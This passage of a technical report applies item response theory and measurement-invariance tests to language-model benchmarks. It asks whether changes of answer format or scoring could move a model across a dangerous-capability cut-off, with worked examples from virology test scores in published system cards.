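If M1 fits significantly better than M0, the item has uniform DIF. If M2 fits significantly better than M1, the DIF is non-uniform. With ability itself as the matching score, the invented item has β₂ = −1.2 and β₃ = 0. The version with the lower cloze discrimination has β₂ = −0.6 and β₃ = −0.75.

The procedure's inventors instead compared M0 with M2 directly, which tests for both kinds at once. Paek simulated the alternatives on a 41-item test and found that the targeted comparisons did consistently but only slightly better than the general one. The likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under each model, also did better than the Wald test, which divides an estimate by its standard error.

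### When the same models take both formats

In practice, evaluators score the same models under both conventions instead of splitting them into two sets. Lee and colleagues ran all 22 of their models through both lettered and cloze scoring. The formulas above don't fit this repeated-measures design because they assume that every answer comes from a different test-taker.

This design gives every format to the same models, so average ability can't differ between formats, and a shift that affects every item can be detected without anchor items. This assumes that the formats test the same ability, which anyone who thinks they test different abilities would dispute. Models also suit this design better than people do, because a person who has answered a question by letter remembers it when answering the written version, whereas a model with fixed weights retains nothing from earlier prompts.

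An evaluator can also compare each model with itself, counting only the models that got an item right in one format and wrong in the other. Out of 1,000 models at ability 0, about 384 would get the invented item right only by letter and 116 only by cloze. Out of 1,000 at ability 2, the counts would be about 135 and 41. The ratio is about 3.3 in both cases, the same odds ratio as before, and the evaluator can find it without knowing any model's ability. If a model has learned the particular fact, that raises its log-odds in both formats and cancels out too.

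Mixing up the two designs leads to errors in both directions. Treating a model's two answers to the same item as if they came from two unrelated models ignores the pairing, so the test misses real format effects. Treating a model's answers to 1,000 items as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about models in general makes the test find effects that aren't real. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reviews the statistical literature on this and reports that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8–12% of the time. The rate is probably higher when several of the models are versions of one base model, since these are hardly separate subjects.

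DIF tests ask whether a format changes some items more than others. The opening question was whether it changes some *models* more than others, and that needs another term. For model *m* and item *i*, with discrimination set to 1 to keep things short, one can write

log-odds = θₘ − *b*ᵢ + *u*ₘᵢ + *c*(γ + *d*ᵢ + *w*ₘ)

where *c* is 0 by letter and 1 by cloze, and *u*ₘᵢ is whatever the model happens to know about that item. The average effect of the format is γ. The item's own departure from that average is *d*ᵢ, which is DIF. The model's own departure is *w*ₘ.

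If *w*ₘ is zero for every model, the format affects them all alike, and one conversion curve per test is enough. If it varies, changing the format raises some models' scores relative to those of equally able models, and no conversion curve can correct for that. A model with a *w*ₘ of −0.5 would get 38% on a set of items where it would otherwise have got 50%. Claiming that each format tests a different ability amounts to claiming that *w*ₘ varies a lot between models and that this variation is stable from one test to the next.

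Meredith argued that item and test bias probably come from latent variables unrelated to what the test was meant to measure. The ability to match a letter to an answer option, which distinguished InstructGPT from GPT-3, is a good candidate for such a variable.

### Paper, screens and written answers

People have long taken the same tests in different formats, and the results are a useful guide to what a small format effect looks like.

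Mead and Drasgow (1993), in *Equivalence of Computerized and Paper-and-Pencil Cognitive Ability Tests*, pooled 159 correlations between paper and computer versions of tests given to young adults and adults. After correction for measurement error, the correlation was 0.97 for tests where the main obstacle is the difficulty of the questions. It was 0.72 for speeded tests, where the questions are easy and the score depends on how many a person gets through. This is probably because the time it takes to press a key or mark a sheet is a large part of performance on a speeded test. The way of answering matters little when answering is much easier than the question itself. A small base model that struggles to produce a letter at all may be closer to the case of the speeded tests.

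However, scores on two versions of a test can correlate highly even if one version gives lower scores. Massachusetts gave the same school exam on paper and online for two years while it moved to computers. *Is the Pen Mightier Than the Keyboard?* (Backes and Cowan, 2019) estimates that taking the test online lowered pupils' scores by about 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in English. A drop of 0.25 would put an average pupil at about the 40th percentile of those who took the test on paper. The drop shrank in the second year but didn't disappear, which suggests that part of it came from unfamiliarity with the online test. Worked examples in a prompt similarly make a model more familiar with a test's format.

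*Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items* (Rodriguez, 2003) combined 56 correlations between multiple-choice and written-answer scores from 29 studies. When both versions used the same question, the corrected correlation was close to 1. When the questions differed, it was significantly lower, especially if the written part was an essay. For people, removing the options seems to change what a test measures much less than changing the question does.

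This is evidence against the strong claim that recognition and production are separate abilities, at least in humans who take ordinary exams. It may not apply to language models, because people taking the same chemistry exam have usually learned both chemistry and how to fill in answer sheets to a fairly similar degree, while models differ far more in how their developers trained them to respond. A constant penalty in one format also wouldn't change the correlation, so even a correlation of 1 would not justify using the same cut-off in both formats.

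### Whether invariance asks too much

One objection to measurement invariance is that almost nothing satisfies it. Sočan calls the full definition "overly restrictive" and difficult to evaluate empirically. Leitgöb and colleagues write that survey data rarely support even full scalar invariance, despite considerable efforts to make questionnaires comparable across countries. Meredith's opening example, which used 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, also fell short. He got a fully satisfactory fit only by letting some tests differ between the sexes in ways that the shared abilities didn't explain. If respected intelligence tests fail, it is unsurprising when a language-model benchmark does too.

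The standard reply is partial invariance, which doesn't require all the loadings and intercepts to match. Some psychometricians have suggested that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough to put both groups on a common scale, even if the other items differ. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found partial invariance insufficient, but also a later, detailed simulation that found it sufficient under various conditions.

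Partial invariance allows latent abilities to be compared if the analyst estimates them with a model that specifies which items are not invariant. It does not correct the plain percentage of right answers, which is what developers publish and attach cut-offs to. The comparison also depends heavily on which two items the analyst trusts to be invariant. If a change of format has made every item harder, there may be no such pair.

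Another approach treats invariance as approximate. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a Bayesian version that starts by assuming all loadings and intercepts differ slightly between groups, by amounts close to zero. It works well when many small differences cancel out, but they advise caution when the differences are large or systematic. Answer formats often have effects that are both large and systematic, so the method seems a poor fit for comparing cloze with lettered scoring. It might suit smaller changes, such as twelve wordings of one prompt.

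The complaint is also weaker for right-or-wrong items than for continuous scores. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* explains that with continuous scores, groups can still be compared if only the noise differs, but with ordered categories the noise has to match too. Right-or-wrong scoring is the simplest case of ordered categories. One can picture an AI model as having a continuous strength of preference for the right answer and getting the mark when that strength passes a threshold. For a standard statistical model of this kind, Meredith asserts that the item curves are the same in every group if and only if strict invariance holds for the underlying strengths.

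Extra noise pushes some strong models below the threshold for a correct answer and lifts some weak ones above it, which flattens the curve relating ability to the chance of answering correctly. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise halves the slope. A format that only adds noise, for instance because the wording of the options shifts the probabilities at random, therefore reduces discrimination and produces non-uniform differential item functioning (DIF). It hurts the strongest models most on items they should find easy, and safety teams most need to measure those models.

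## What invariance tests on language models have found

Researchers now often fit item response models to language-model benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fits them to 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items. Most researchers use these models to find faulty questions or pick informative ones, and few check whether a question works the same way under two conditions.

Searches of the preprint server arXiv returned no study that fits an invariance model to cloze and lettered scores from the same language models, or to their multiple-choice and free answers. The closest evidence on capability tests comes from a study that changed the language of the questions.

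### Translated questions

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and they selected 400 exam questions in seven languages from Global MMLU. They ran 102 models on MGSM and 103 on the Global MMLU questions. All were open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters that had been further trained to follow instructions.

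A model may do worse in Swahili than in English on every question. To separate this general effect from DIF in individual items, Dhar and colleagues ranked the items by difficulty in each language and chose as anchors the quarter whose ranks moved least. On MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test. They used the anchors to align each language's difficulty scale with the English one, then tested how far every other item had shifted. They corrected for multiple tests, aiming to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged items.

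On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the tested items showed differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English, and the mean size of the shift was 1.14 logits, enough to turn an even chance of success into 24% or 76%. On MMLU, the averages were 31.8% and 1.50 logits. Across both benchmarks, a model that would otherwise have had an even chance saw that chance change by about 22 percentage points on average, and by about 38 points on the items that showed DIF.

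These are the MMLU results by language:

| Language | Items with DIF (%) | Mean shift (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0 | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4 | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3 | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1 | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6 | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1 | 2.67 |

Swahili greatly raises the average share of MMLU items with DIF, which is about 24% without it. Japanese shows hardly more DIF than German, so how well the models know a language probably matters more than its similarity to English.

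The shares of questions flagged for DIF in each subject are harder to interpret. Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions keep their order of difficulty across languages better than other questions, yet the science and mathematics group had the largest share flagged (45.1%) and the humanities the smallest (23.5%). These shares depend partly on how easily the test can detect a shift in difficulty. Business questions shifted more on average than science and mathematics questions (1.84 logits against 1.66), but the test flagged only 32.6% of them.

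The choice of anchors also affects the headline figures. Dhar and colleagues chose stable anchors using the same answers they then tested. If none of the 63 anchors has DIF, the share of questions with DIF across all of MGSM is about 36%, not 48%. The researchers also didn't compare the English questions with reworded English versions, so we can't tell how much DIF rewording alone would cause.

Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty, although discrimination may differ more between languages. On MGSM, the rank correlation between two languages' discrimination values averaged 0.10. Within the same language, discrimination values estimated from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.61. Noise therefore doesn't explain most of the disagreement between languages, and many items may have non-uniform DIF. Dhar and colleagues couldn't test for it because they had no items with stable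 discrimination to use as anchors.

The percentages for translation can't be used to estimate the percentages for answer format. Translation rewrites every question and can introduce a different problem into each one. Switching from lettered to cloze scoring doesn't change the question's wording, so more of the effect might fall equally on all items. But cloze scores also depend on the length and wording of each option, which vary from item to item.

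DIF in half the items also doesn't necessarily make a total score unfair, because shifts in opposite directions cancel. If the changes were independent, normally distributed and 22 points in size on average, they would typically move the score by about 2 points on a 250-item test and about 4 points on a 40-item test. The study doesn't estimate whether translation hurts some models more than others of equal ability, which would matter most for a cut-off.

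### Two kinds of MMLU record on one scale

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, came closer to comparing answer formats. They combined MMLU records from two sources. The Open LLM Leaderboard's records give the probability that a model assigned to the right option, while HELM's show only whether the single token the model wrote was right. They fitted one two-parameter model to both sets of records, separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and counted a probability of 0.7 as seven-tenths of a right answer.

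This method assumes invariance instead of testing it. It assumes that a model of a given ability has the same expected result on an item in both sources. Of the 6,544 models in the data, 22 appear in both sources. HELM's records generally gave these 22 higher ability estimates than the other source did, which casts doubt on the assumption.

Much of that gap arises because the leaderboard records the probability a model puts on the right letter, while HELM scores the model's top choice. A model that puts 60% on the right letter for every question averages 0.6 in the leaderboard's records but 1.0 in HELM. When Takayama and Shimizu took the top choice from the leaderboard's probabilities too, the average scores came much closer. The remaining differences varied in size and direction across models and subjects.

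A format that affects some models more than others would produce this pattern. But the prompts also differed between the sources, and the model versions may have too. Both sources list the options, so the comparison doesn't include cloze scoring or free answers. Takayama and Shimizu write that a more direct test would need both kinds of response from the same fixed models under matched prompts.

### Graders and questionnaires

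A method for checking automatic graders could carry over to answer formats. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, studied language models that grade texts on a scale, such as 1 to 5. They made small changes to the grader's prompt by adding typing errors, adding line breaks or swapping in synonyms. In their model, the probability that a text of quality θ gets a score of at least *k* under wording *p* is

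P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−αₚ(θ − βₚₖ)))

Each wording has its own discrimination α and thresholds β, but a text has the same quality θ under every wording. The thresholds rise if a wording makes the grader harsher, and the discrimination falls if it makes the grader worse at telling good texts from bad ones. An evaluator could replace the wordings with answer formats and the texts with language models, and add a difficulty for each question. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, this gives the two-parameter model with separate parameters for each format.

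Choi and colleagues measure only how much the spread of quality among texts with the same score changes between wordings, and they accept a variation below 10%. The evaluator would therefore also have to add a test of invariance.

Choi and colleagues also restrict their method to small edits, because they regard a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument. Changing the answer format restructures the prompt, so the evaluator couldn't assume that θ means the same thing in both formats.

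Other invariance research on language models uses personality and survey questionnaires, mostly to compare models with people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites several studies in which models' answers don't group into the same traits as people's answers to the same questionnaires. This means invariance fails between people and models, but it doesn't show whether two answer formats give consistent results.

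Contreras also compared two answer formats. Models rated statements about their own behaviour and chose among four responses to short scenarios. Both formats were meant to measure the same tendencies, but the models' rankings on one were unrelated to their rankings on the other, with an average correlation of −0.07. This is weak evidence about capability tests, because the scenarios differed from the statements in content as well as format and had no right answers.

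*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses item response models to score both ratings and forced choices, so statistical tools exist for handling the two formats together.

### Why the direct test is difficult

Tests for DIF in individual items tend to miss it unless they include many models. If 20 models at ability 0 took the invented item from the last section in both formats, about 8 would get it right only in the letter format and 2 only in the cloze format. Even if format made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine.

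Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often don't meet the conditions of human testing. A benchmark may have thousands of items but only a few dozen models, whose abilities may not follow a normal distribution.

Researchers can get more information from each model by using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks. In simulations in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026), this reduced the number of test-takers needed by a factor of 30 to 60. But the simulated probabilities were typically within a percentage point of what the item response model predicted, which is very optimistic for real models. When Takayama and Shimizu simulated noisier probabilities, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 with right-or-wrong marks.

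Using probabilities can also make an invariance test misleading. If a format makes a model more confident without changing its top choice, the test may show DIF even though no score has changed. Asking a model the same question repeatedly avoids this and reduces noise, but it doesn't increase the number of test-takers.

Many models are also closely related, because developers train them on much the same data or build them from the same base model. Suppose 100 models form 20 families of five, and that answers within a family have a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for ability. The usual formula for the effective sample size, with *n* models in families of *m* and a correlation of *r*, is

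*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

This gives 100 ÷ 3, or about 33 independent models. An analyst who counts all 100 will get standard errors that are too small, and may mistake one family's quirk for DIF. Family patterns appear in real data. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted estimated ability against average probability, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band.

One remedy is to repeat the analysis with each family left out in turn, as Contreras did for 17 developers. Four of the five traits stayed largely stable, but the verbosity trait changed greatly without OpenAI's four models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated item difficulty from 102 models and left out all relatives of the models they planned to evaluate. This keeps a model's relatives from influencing its test, but the 102 models may still be related to one another.

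The choice of models matters even if the models are unrelated to each other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that estimates of difficulty and ability depend on which models are in the sample. Parameters estimated from small open models may therefore be wrong for the strongest new models.

Another obstacle is that a model's abilities may not lie on one scale. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) lists this as a typical reason for invariance to fail. If a chemistry test requires both recall and calculation, and a format makes calculation harder, all the calculation items will seem to have differential item functioning (DIF).

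In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis, a single component explained 64% of the variation in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra. More than a quarter of all MMLU items, including 66 of the 166 on virology, didn't separate strong models from weak ones.

Safety tests are even less uniform. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three broad dimensions in the results. Some benchmarks were negatively correlated, because one rewards refusing harmful requests and another rewards answering harmless ones.

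Researchers usually respond by fitting each benchmark or subject separately. Hofmann and colleagues also tried using statistical models with several abilities, and using a single scale for all six of their benchmarks, but both gave worse results.

Evidence that a test measures a single ability also needs checking. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson tested 29 models on 428 very hard questions. That was too few models for a standard factor analysis, so they calculated an index of how far one ability explains the results, and got 0.998 out of 1. But they derived the index from a model that already assumed a single ability, and their formula gives a value near 1 for almost any long test. Even if every item loaded only weakly (0.3) on the common factor, 428 items would give 0.98.

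A DIF test needs each model's answer to each item, but published results are often averages. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines average scores from many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the index's method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fit these to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many of the scores come from outside sources, which generally didn't test every model with the same set-up.

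The effect of a harder answer format on such an index depends on which models were tested in it. If every model took a benchmark in that format, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would rise. If only one developer's models did, their estimated capability would fall, and the format effect would look like a lack of ability. The index wouldn't show shifts on single items in either case.

An evaluator could treat the lettered and cloze versions of a test as separate benchmarks and compare their difficulties and slopes, but would still need the individual answers to detect differential item functioning (DIF). *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (2026) argues that evaluation research can't become rigorous without such data.

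Averages can still show very large differences between models. In Lee and colleagues' HellaSwag results with five worked examples, switching from letters to cloze lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about 0.6 logits and raised the score of the base version of Mistral Nemo by about 1.5. Nobody has established how large such differences are on tests of dangerous knowledge.

### A study that would answer the question

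Whether one conversion between formats would work for all models depends on how much *w*ₘ, each model's departure from the format's average effect, varies between them. Estimating that variation takes far fewer models than finding DIF in single items, because a benchmark has many items for measuring each *w*ₘ.

Suppose a model gets 100 items right only under letter scoring and another 100 right only under cloze scoring. The standard error of its format effect is √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14 logits. With 20 independent models, the standard error of the spread of these effects is about 16% of the spread, so the estimate is easily precise enough to distinguish a spread of 0.1 logits from one of 0.5.

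A study that also looked for DIF in single items could have this design:

- **Models:** About 100 open-weight models from at least 20 families, including the strongest available. Closed models could join the comparison of lettered and free answers, which doesn't need probabilities.
- **Items:** About 1,400 questions on one subject that make sense without options and have a single right answer. If a quarter of them fail to separate strong models from weak ones, as on MMLU, about 1,000 useful items remain. The 1,076 WMDP-Bio questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept for cloze scoring would be a good start.
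- **Responses:** Every model answers every item once by cloze, four times by letter with the options rotated, and four times in its own words. It also answers once by letter with a slightly reworded prompt, as a control. All the prompts contain five worked examples.
- **Anchors:** Another 200 questions on the same subject with short answers that a program can check. Every model answers these in one fixed format, and the researchers choose them before seeing any results.

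The main items would need 1.4 million responses, about two and a half times as many as Dhar and colleagues collected. Their model runs took about 280 hours on a single data-centre graphics processor. Larger models and long written reasoning would cost more, but a well-funded laboratory or government institute could afford it.

To check the grader, people should also mark a sample of the free answers without knowing which model wrote them.

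The researchers could build up the log-odds equation from the last section one term at a time, starting with the average format effect γ, then adding each item's departure *d*ᵢ, and finally each model's departure *w*ₘ, part of which its family may share. At each step, they would check whether the new term improves predictions of held-out answers. Comparisons with free answers would also need a guessing floor for the multiple-choice version.

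They should then estimate *w*ₘ separately on two halves of the items. If the halves agree, the differences between models are stable, as we would expect if formats test different abilities. The anchors would help show whether lettered or cloze scores track subject knowledge better. If *w*ₘ varied no more between formats than between the two wordings of the lettered prompt, one conversion curve would probably work for all the models.

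*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) models the probability of every option, not only the right one. Applying this method to the probabilities from both formats could show whether cloze scoring makes models more likely to choose particular wrong answers, such as those with common wording.

Researchers could use the item-level answers from Lee and colleagues' comparison of 22 models to make a first estimate of how much *w*ₘ varies between lettered and cloze scoring.

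## When a change of scoring could move a model across a cut-off

If the cut-off on a test is 50%, a model that scores 90% stays above it even if a new answer format lowers its score by 20 points, but a change of six points could move a model that scores 55% below it. A safety team can work out how large a format effect would have to be to reverse its finding, even without knowing how large such effects usually are.

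A finding is at risk when the distance from the score to the cut-off is no larger than the plausible format shift plus the sampling error. To turn this into a probability, let *S* be the model's score, *c* the cut-off and *m* the average change in score when evaluators switch formats. Individual models depart from that average with a standard deviation of *s*, and the sampling error is *e*. If the model is above the cut-off now, the chance that it would fall below in the other format is

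Φ((*c* − *S* − *m*) ÷ √(*s*² + *e*²))

where Φ is again the normal probability of a value below a given point. For a model now below the cut-off, the chance of rising above it is one minus this.

Suppose a model scores 58% against a cut-off of 50%, changing the format doesn't change scores on average, *s* is 4 points and *e* is 3 points. The combined standard deviation is 5 points. The model is 8 points above the cut-off, or 1.6 standard deviations, so the chance that it falls below the cut-off under the new format is about 5%. If the new format instead lowers scores by 5 points on average, the chance rises to 27%.

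Strictly, this is the chance that two formats give opposite findings. It is also the chance of misclassifying the model if the evaluators chose the cut-off for one format but tested the model in the other.

### A cut-off belongs to a format

Suppose every item on a test is like the invented one used earlier to explain item response models, with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0 by letter and 0.8 by cloze. A model with an ability of 0.5 has log-odds of 1.5 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.75 by letter, which gives a score of 68%. By cloze, its log-odds are 1.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.45, which gives 39%. With a cut-off of 50%, the model passes only when it is scored by letter.

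A 50% score does not represent a fixed level of ability, because a model needs an ability of 0 to reach it when scored by letter and 0.8 when scored by cloze. A team that switched from letter to cloze scoring and kept its 50% cut-off would therefore unintentionally raise the ability needed to reach it, and would stop flagging every model with an ability between 0 and 0.8.

Linking means finding the score on one scale that corresponds to a given score on another. On these items, 50% by letter corresponds to 23% by cloze, so the linked cut-off is 23%, and the model with 39% passes again.

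The example leaves out guessing, which is why its 23% cut-off is below the 25% that guessing gives on a four-option test. With a floor of 25%, the lettered cut-off for an ability of 0 rises to 62.5% and the cloze cut-off to 42%.

Linking corrects only for the average effect of the format. Suppose that the effect on individual models differs from that average by *w*, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. If the team keeps the 50% cut-off, a model of ability 0.5 has an 82% chance of scoring below it under cloze scoring. With the linked cut-off, the chance is 7%.

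### Counting the wrong decisions

A test can clearly violate measurement invariance without changing many decisions. Millsap and Kwok (2004), in *Evaluating the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection in Two Populations*, proposed measuring how much a violation matters by the wrong decisions it causes. They considered employers and universities that use one test to select people from two groups when only some of its items are invariant.

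Their method starts from the loadings, intercepts and noise variances in each group. Assuming normal distributions, they use these to work out how ability and total score vary together. They then set one cut-off for the ability a person should need to qualify and another for the total score used to select people. The two cut-offs divide each group into people who are rightly selected, wrongly selected, rightly rejected and wrongly rejected. Repeating the calculation as if every item were invariant shows how many of the errors come from the lack of invariance and how many from ordinary noise.

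The same count can be done for answer formats, using 1,000 hypothetical models with normally distributed abilities. The 500 models above the average have a dangerous capability. The test measures ability with a random error of 0.5 standard deviations, and the cut-off is 50% throughout.

| Outcome | By letter | By cloze, a quarter of items harder | By cloze, every item harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, flagged | 426 | 386 | 233 |
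| Capable, missed | 74 | 114 | 267 |
| Not capable, flagged | 74 | 43 | 5 |
| Not capable, cleared | 426 | 457 | 495 |

"Harder" means harder by 0.8, as in the example above. When only a quarter of the items change, the team misses an additional 40 capable models. When all of them change, it misses more than half of the capable models. False alarms also nearly disappear, so a team that judged the test by how often its alarms were right would think the switch to cloze had improved it.

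### Anthropic's virology scores

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a real change of scoring. Anthropic had updated its version of the virology test VCT to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models, and it reported two older models' scores under both versions. Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. The new Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.

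Anthropic's cut-off is the human expert average of 22.1%, and the lowest of the new scores is 33 points above it. The two models' scores changed by −4 and +3 points, which gives a standard deviation of about 5 points. The sampling error for a score near 57% on 322 questions is 2.8 points. Combining the two gives 5.7 points, and the 33-point gap is almost six times that. Two models are far too few to estimate a standard deviation, but even if the true standard deviation were twice as high, no change of this kind would bring any of these models near the cut-off.

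The two older models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, did switch order, and Anthropic had used a comparison between them to decide which tests to run. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic explained that it had run only automated tests, with no expert red teaming or uplift trials, because Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5. Opus 5 was 3 points ahead on the old VCT but is 4 points behind on the new one. Anthropic relied on other evidence, including Opus 5's weaker results on long scientific tasks. But the gap is often very small when the threshold is another model's score, and a company that went by VCT alone could have ordered or skipped the human trials depending on which software version it used.

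Some of Opus 5's fall may come from which versions of the model were tested, rather than from the software. Anthropic originally tested several versions from different stages of training and reported the highest score on each test, which tends to select scores that are high partly by chance. If the rerun used a single version, its scores would have benefited less from chance.

A change of scoring could much more easily move a model across the cut-off on the long-form virology tasks, which require a model to plan a complex process from start to finish. Anthropic counts an overall score above 0.80 on these tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on the first. If changes in scoring shifted results on that task with a standard deviation of 0.03, its chance of falling below the cut-off would be Φ(−0.01 ÷ 0.03), or about 37%. The 0.03 is an assumption, so the table also shows the chances for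 two other values. It covers the five models with scores on this task in Anthropic's 2026 system cards.

| Model | Score, first task | Chance of crossing if the standard deviation is 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.82 | 2% | 25% | 37% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 16% | 37% | 43% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.77 | 0.1% | 16% | 31% |
| Opus 5 | 0.802 | 42% | 47% | 49% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 16% | 37% | 43% |

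Under any of these assumptions, Opus 5 has a roughly even chance of falling on either side of the cut-off. The finding also depends on rounding, since its score of 0.802 is above 0.80 but would not be if Anthropic had reported it to two decimal places, as it did the other scores. On the second task, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.87, and with a standard deviation of 0.03 it has only a 1% chance of crossing the cut-off.

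Mythos 5 is the only model in the table that scored below the cut-off, largely because it wrote less. Anthropic found that its answers were typically shorter than those of Opus 4.7 and often left out small steps that earn credit under the marking scheme. Two earlier models had cleared the cut-off, but Anthropic does not think Mythos 5 is less capable in this area, and overall it found significant gains over Mythos Preview.

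It isn't obvious whether to correct scores for length. OpenAI does so on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations marked in a similar way. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. It estimated the rate by running several models at different levels of verbosity. The adjustment raised GPT-5.3 Instant's score from 47.9 to 49.6. But for a beginner who wants to carry out a dangerous procedure, the small steps in a longer answer may be the help they need, though they could also ask the model for more detail. A better test would include that follow-up request and mark the reply.

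None of this changed how Anthropic classified the models, because it already treats them as having the lower-threshold capability by default.

### Which version of the test the experts took

VCT has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio, the pandemic-prevention group that led the work, says in its post *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that the questions can be asked in multiple-choice or open-ended form.

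Reed and colleagues point out that the experts' average of 22.1% comes from the multiple-response version, where each question listed four to ten statements and the experts had to select all the true ones and none of the false ones.

OpenAI used the easier single-select version, with one right option, when it tested o3 in April 2025, and OpenAI gave the average human score as 40%. As mentioned earlier, o3 and o1 both scored 59% in that version, against 44% and 35% in the multiple-response one. The question sets differed slightly, but the figures are close enough to show what happens when someone mixes the formats:

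| Model's score | Human score | o1 minus humans | o3 minus humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-select | Single-select (40%) | +19 | +19 |
| Multiple-response | Multiple-response (22.1%) | +13 | +22 |
| Single-select | Multiple-response (22.1%) | +37 | +37 |
| Multiple-response | Single-select (40%) | −5 | +4 |

o1 scores higher than the experts when both answer in the same format, whether single-select or multiple-response. Comparing o1's multiple-response score with the experts' single-select average would make it look worse than them. The reverse comparison would roughly double or triple its lead. Switching from single-select to multiple-response also lowered o1's score by 24 points but o3's by only 15, so a conversion based on either model would have been wrong for the other.

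Although the formats matched, SecureBio gave each virologist only a selection of questions from their own specialties, while the models answered the whole test. SecureBio therefore also compared each model with each expert on just the questions that expert had received. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6% on the whole test, did better than 75% of the experts on their own questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6%, did better than 81%.

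This affects OpenAI's cut-off. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the 78th percentile of the 36 experts scored 30.8%, and it rounds this to 31% as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pass that cut-off, although it ranked below the 80th percentile on matched questions. A straight line between the Claude and Gemini figures suggests that the 80th percentile on matched questions corresponds to a whole-test score of about 37%. The 31% cut-off is more cautious, but it represents slightly less skill than the "80th percentile" label suggests.

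The human score also depends on the set of questions. Beam's developers used only the text questions from a 279-question version, for which the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an expert score of 21.1%. That difference is trivial, but the choice of which experts to match matters. A model scoring 25% would be notable by Anthropic's standard, which is the expert average, but well short of OpenAI's.

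### Why all-or-nothing marks exaggerate small changes

If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its probability of getting full marks on a question with *k* statements is *p*ᵏ. The table shows the resulting scores for the shortest, mid-length and longest questions on VCT.

| Right on each statement (%) | Score with 4 statements (%) | With 7 (%) | With 10 (%) |
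|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 41 | 21 | 11 |
| 90 | 66 | 48 | 35 |
| 92 | 72 | 56 | 43 |
| 94 | 78 | 65 | 54 |

With seven statements, a model that judges about 92% of them correctly would gain about four points in its score from one more percentage point of accuracy per statement. The experts' score of 22.1% would correspond to about 81% accuracy per statement, and Claude's scores of 0.55 to 0.59 to between 91.8% and 92.7%. The changes that reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could therefore come from a difference of less than one percentage point in accuracy per statement.

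Small faults in the software that reads the answers are magnified in the same way. If it added or dropped one statement in 50 by mistake, a score of 56% would fall to 49%.

The independence assumption makes the effect look larger than it probably is. A model that misunderstands the experiment will often get several statements wrong at once, but it loses only one question for them. The magnification is also useful because it enlarges real differences as well as accidental ones, which may be why the multiple-response version separated o3 from o1 when the single-select version did not. The multiple-response version also makes guessing nearly useless, since choosing at random whether to tick each of seven statements succeeds once in 128 tries on average.

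SecureBio's DNA synthesis screening test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order and still assemble into a virus. Its rule is harsher, because a design must meet all five criteria. All the models Anthropic tested got the maximum on two of them. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 met all five for one of ten viruses, Mythos 5 for two and Opus 5 for seven. Differences this large between models with similar results elsewhere suggest that the count depends heavily on how the grading program scores the other three criteria. Anthropic also doubts the test, because the program may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not, and it plans to drop the test.

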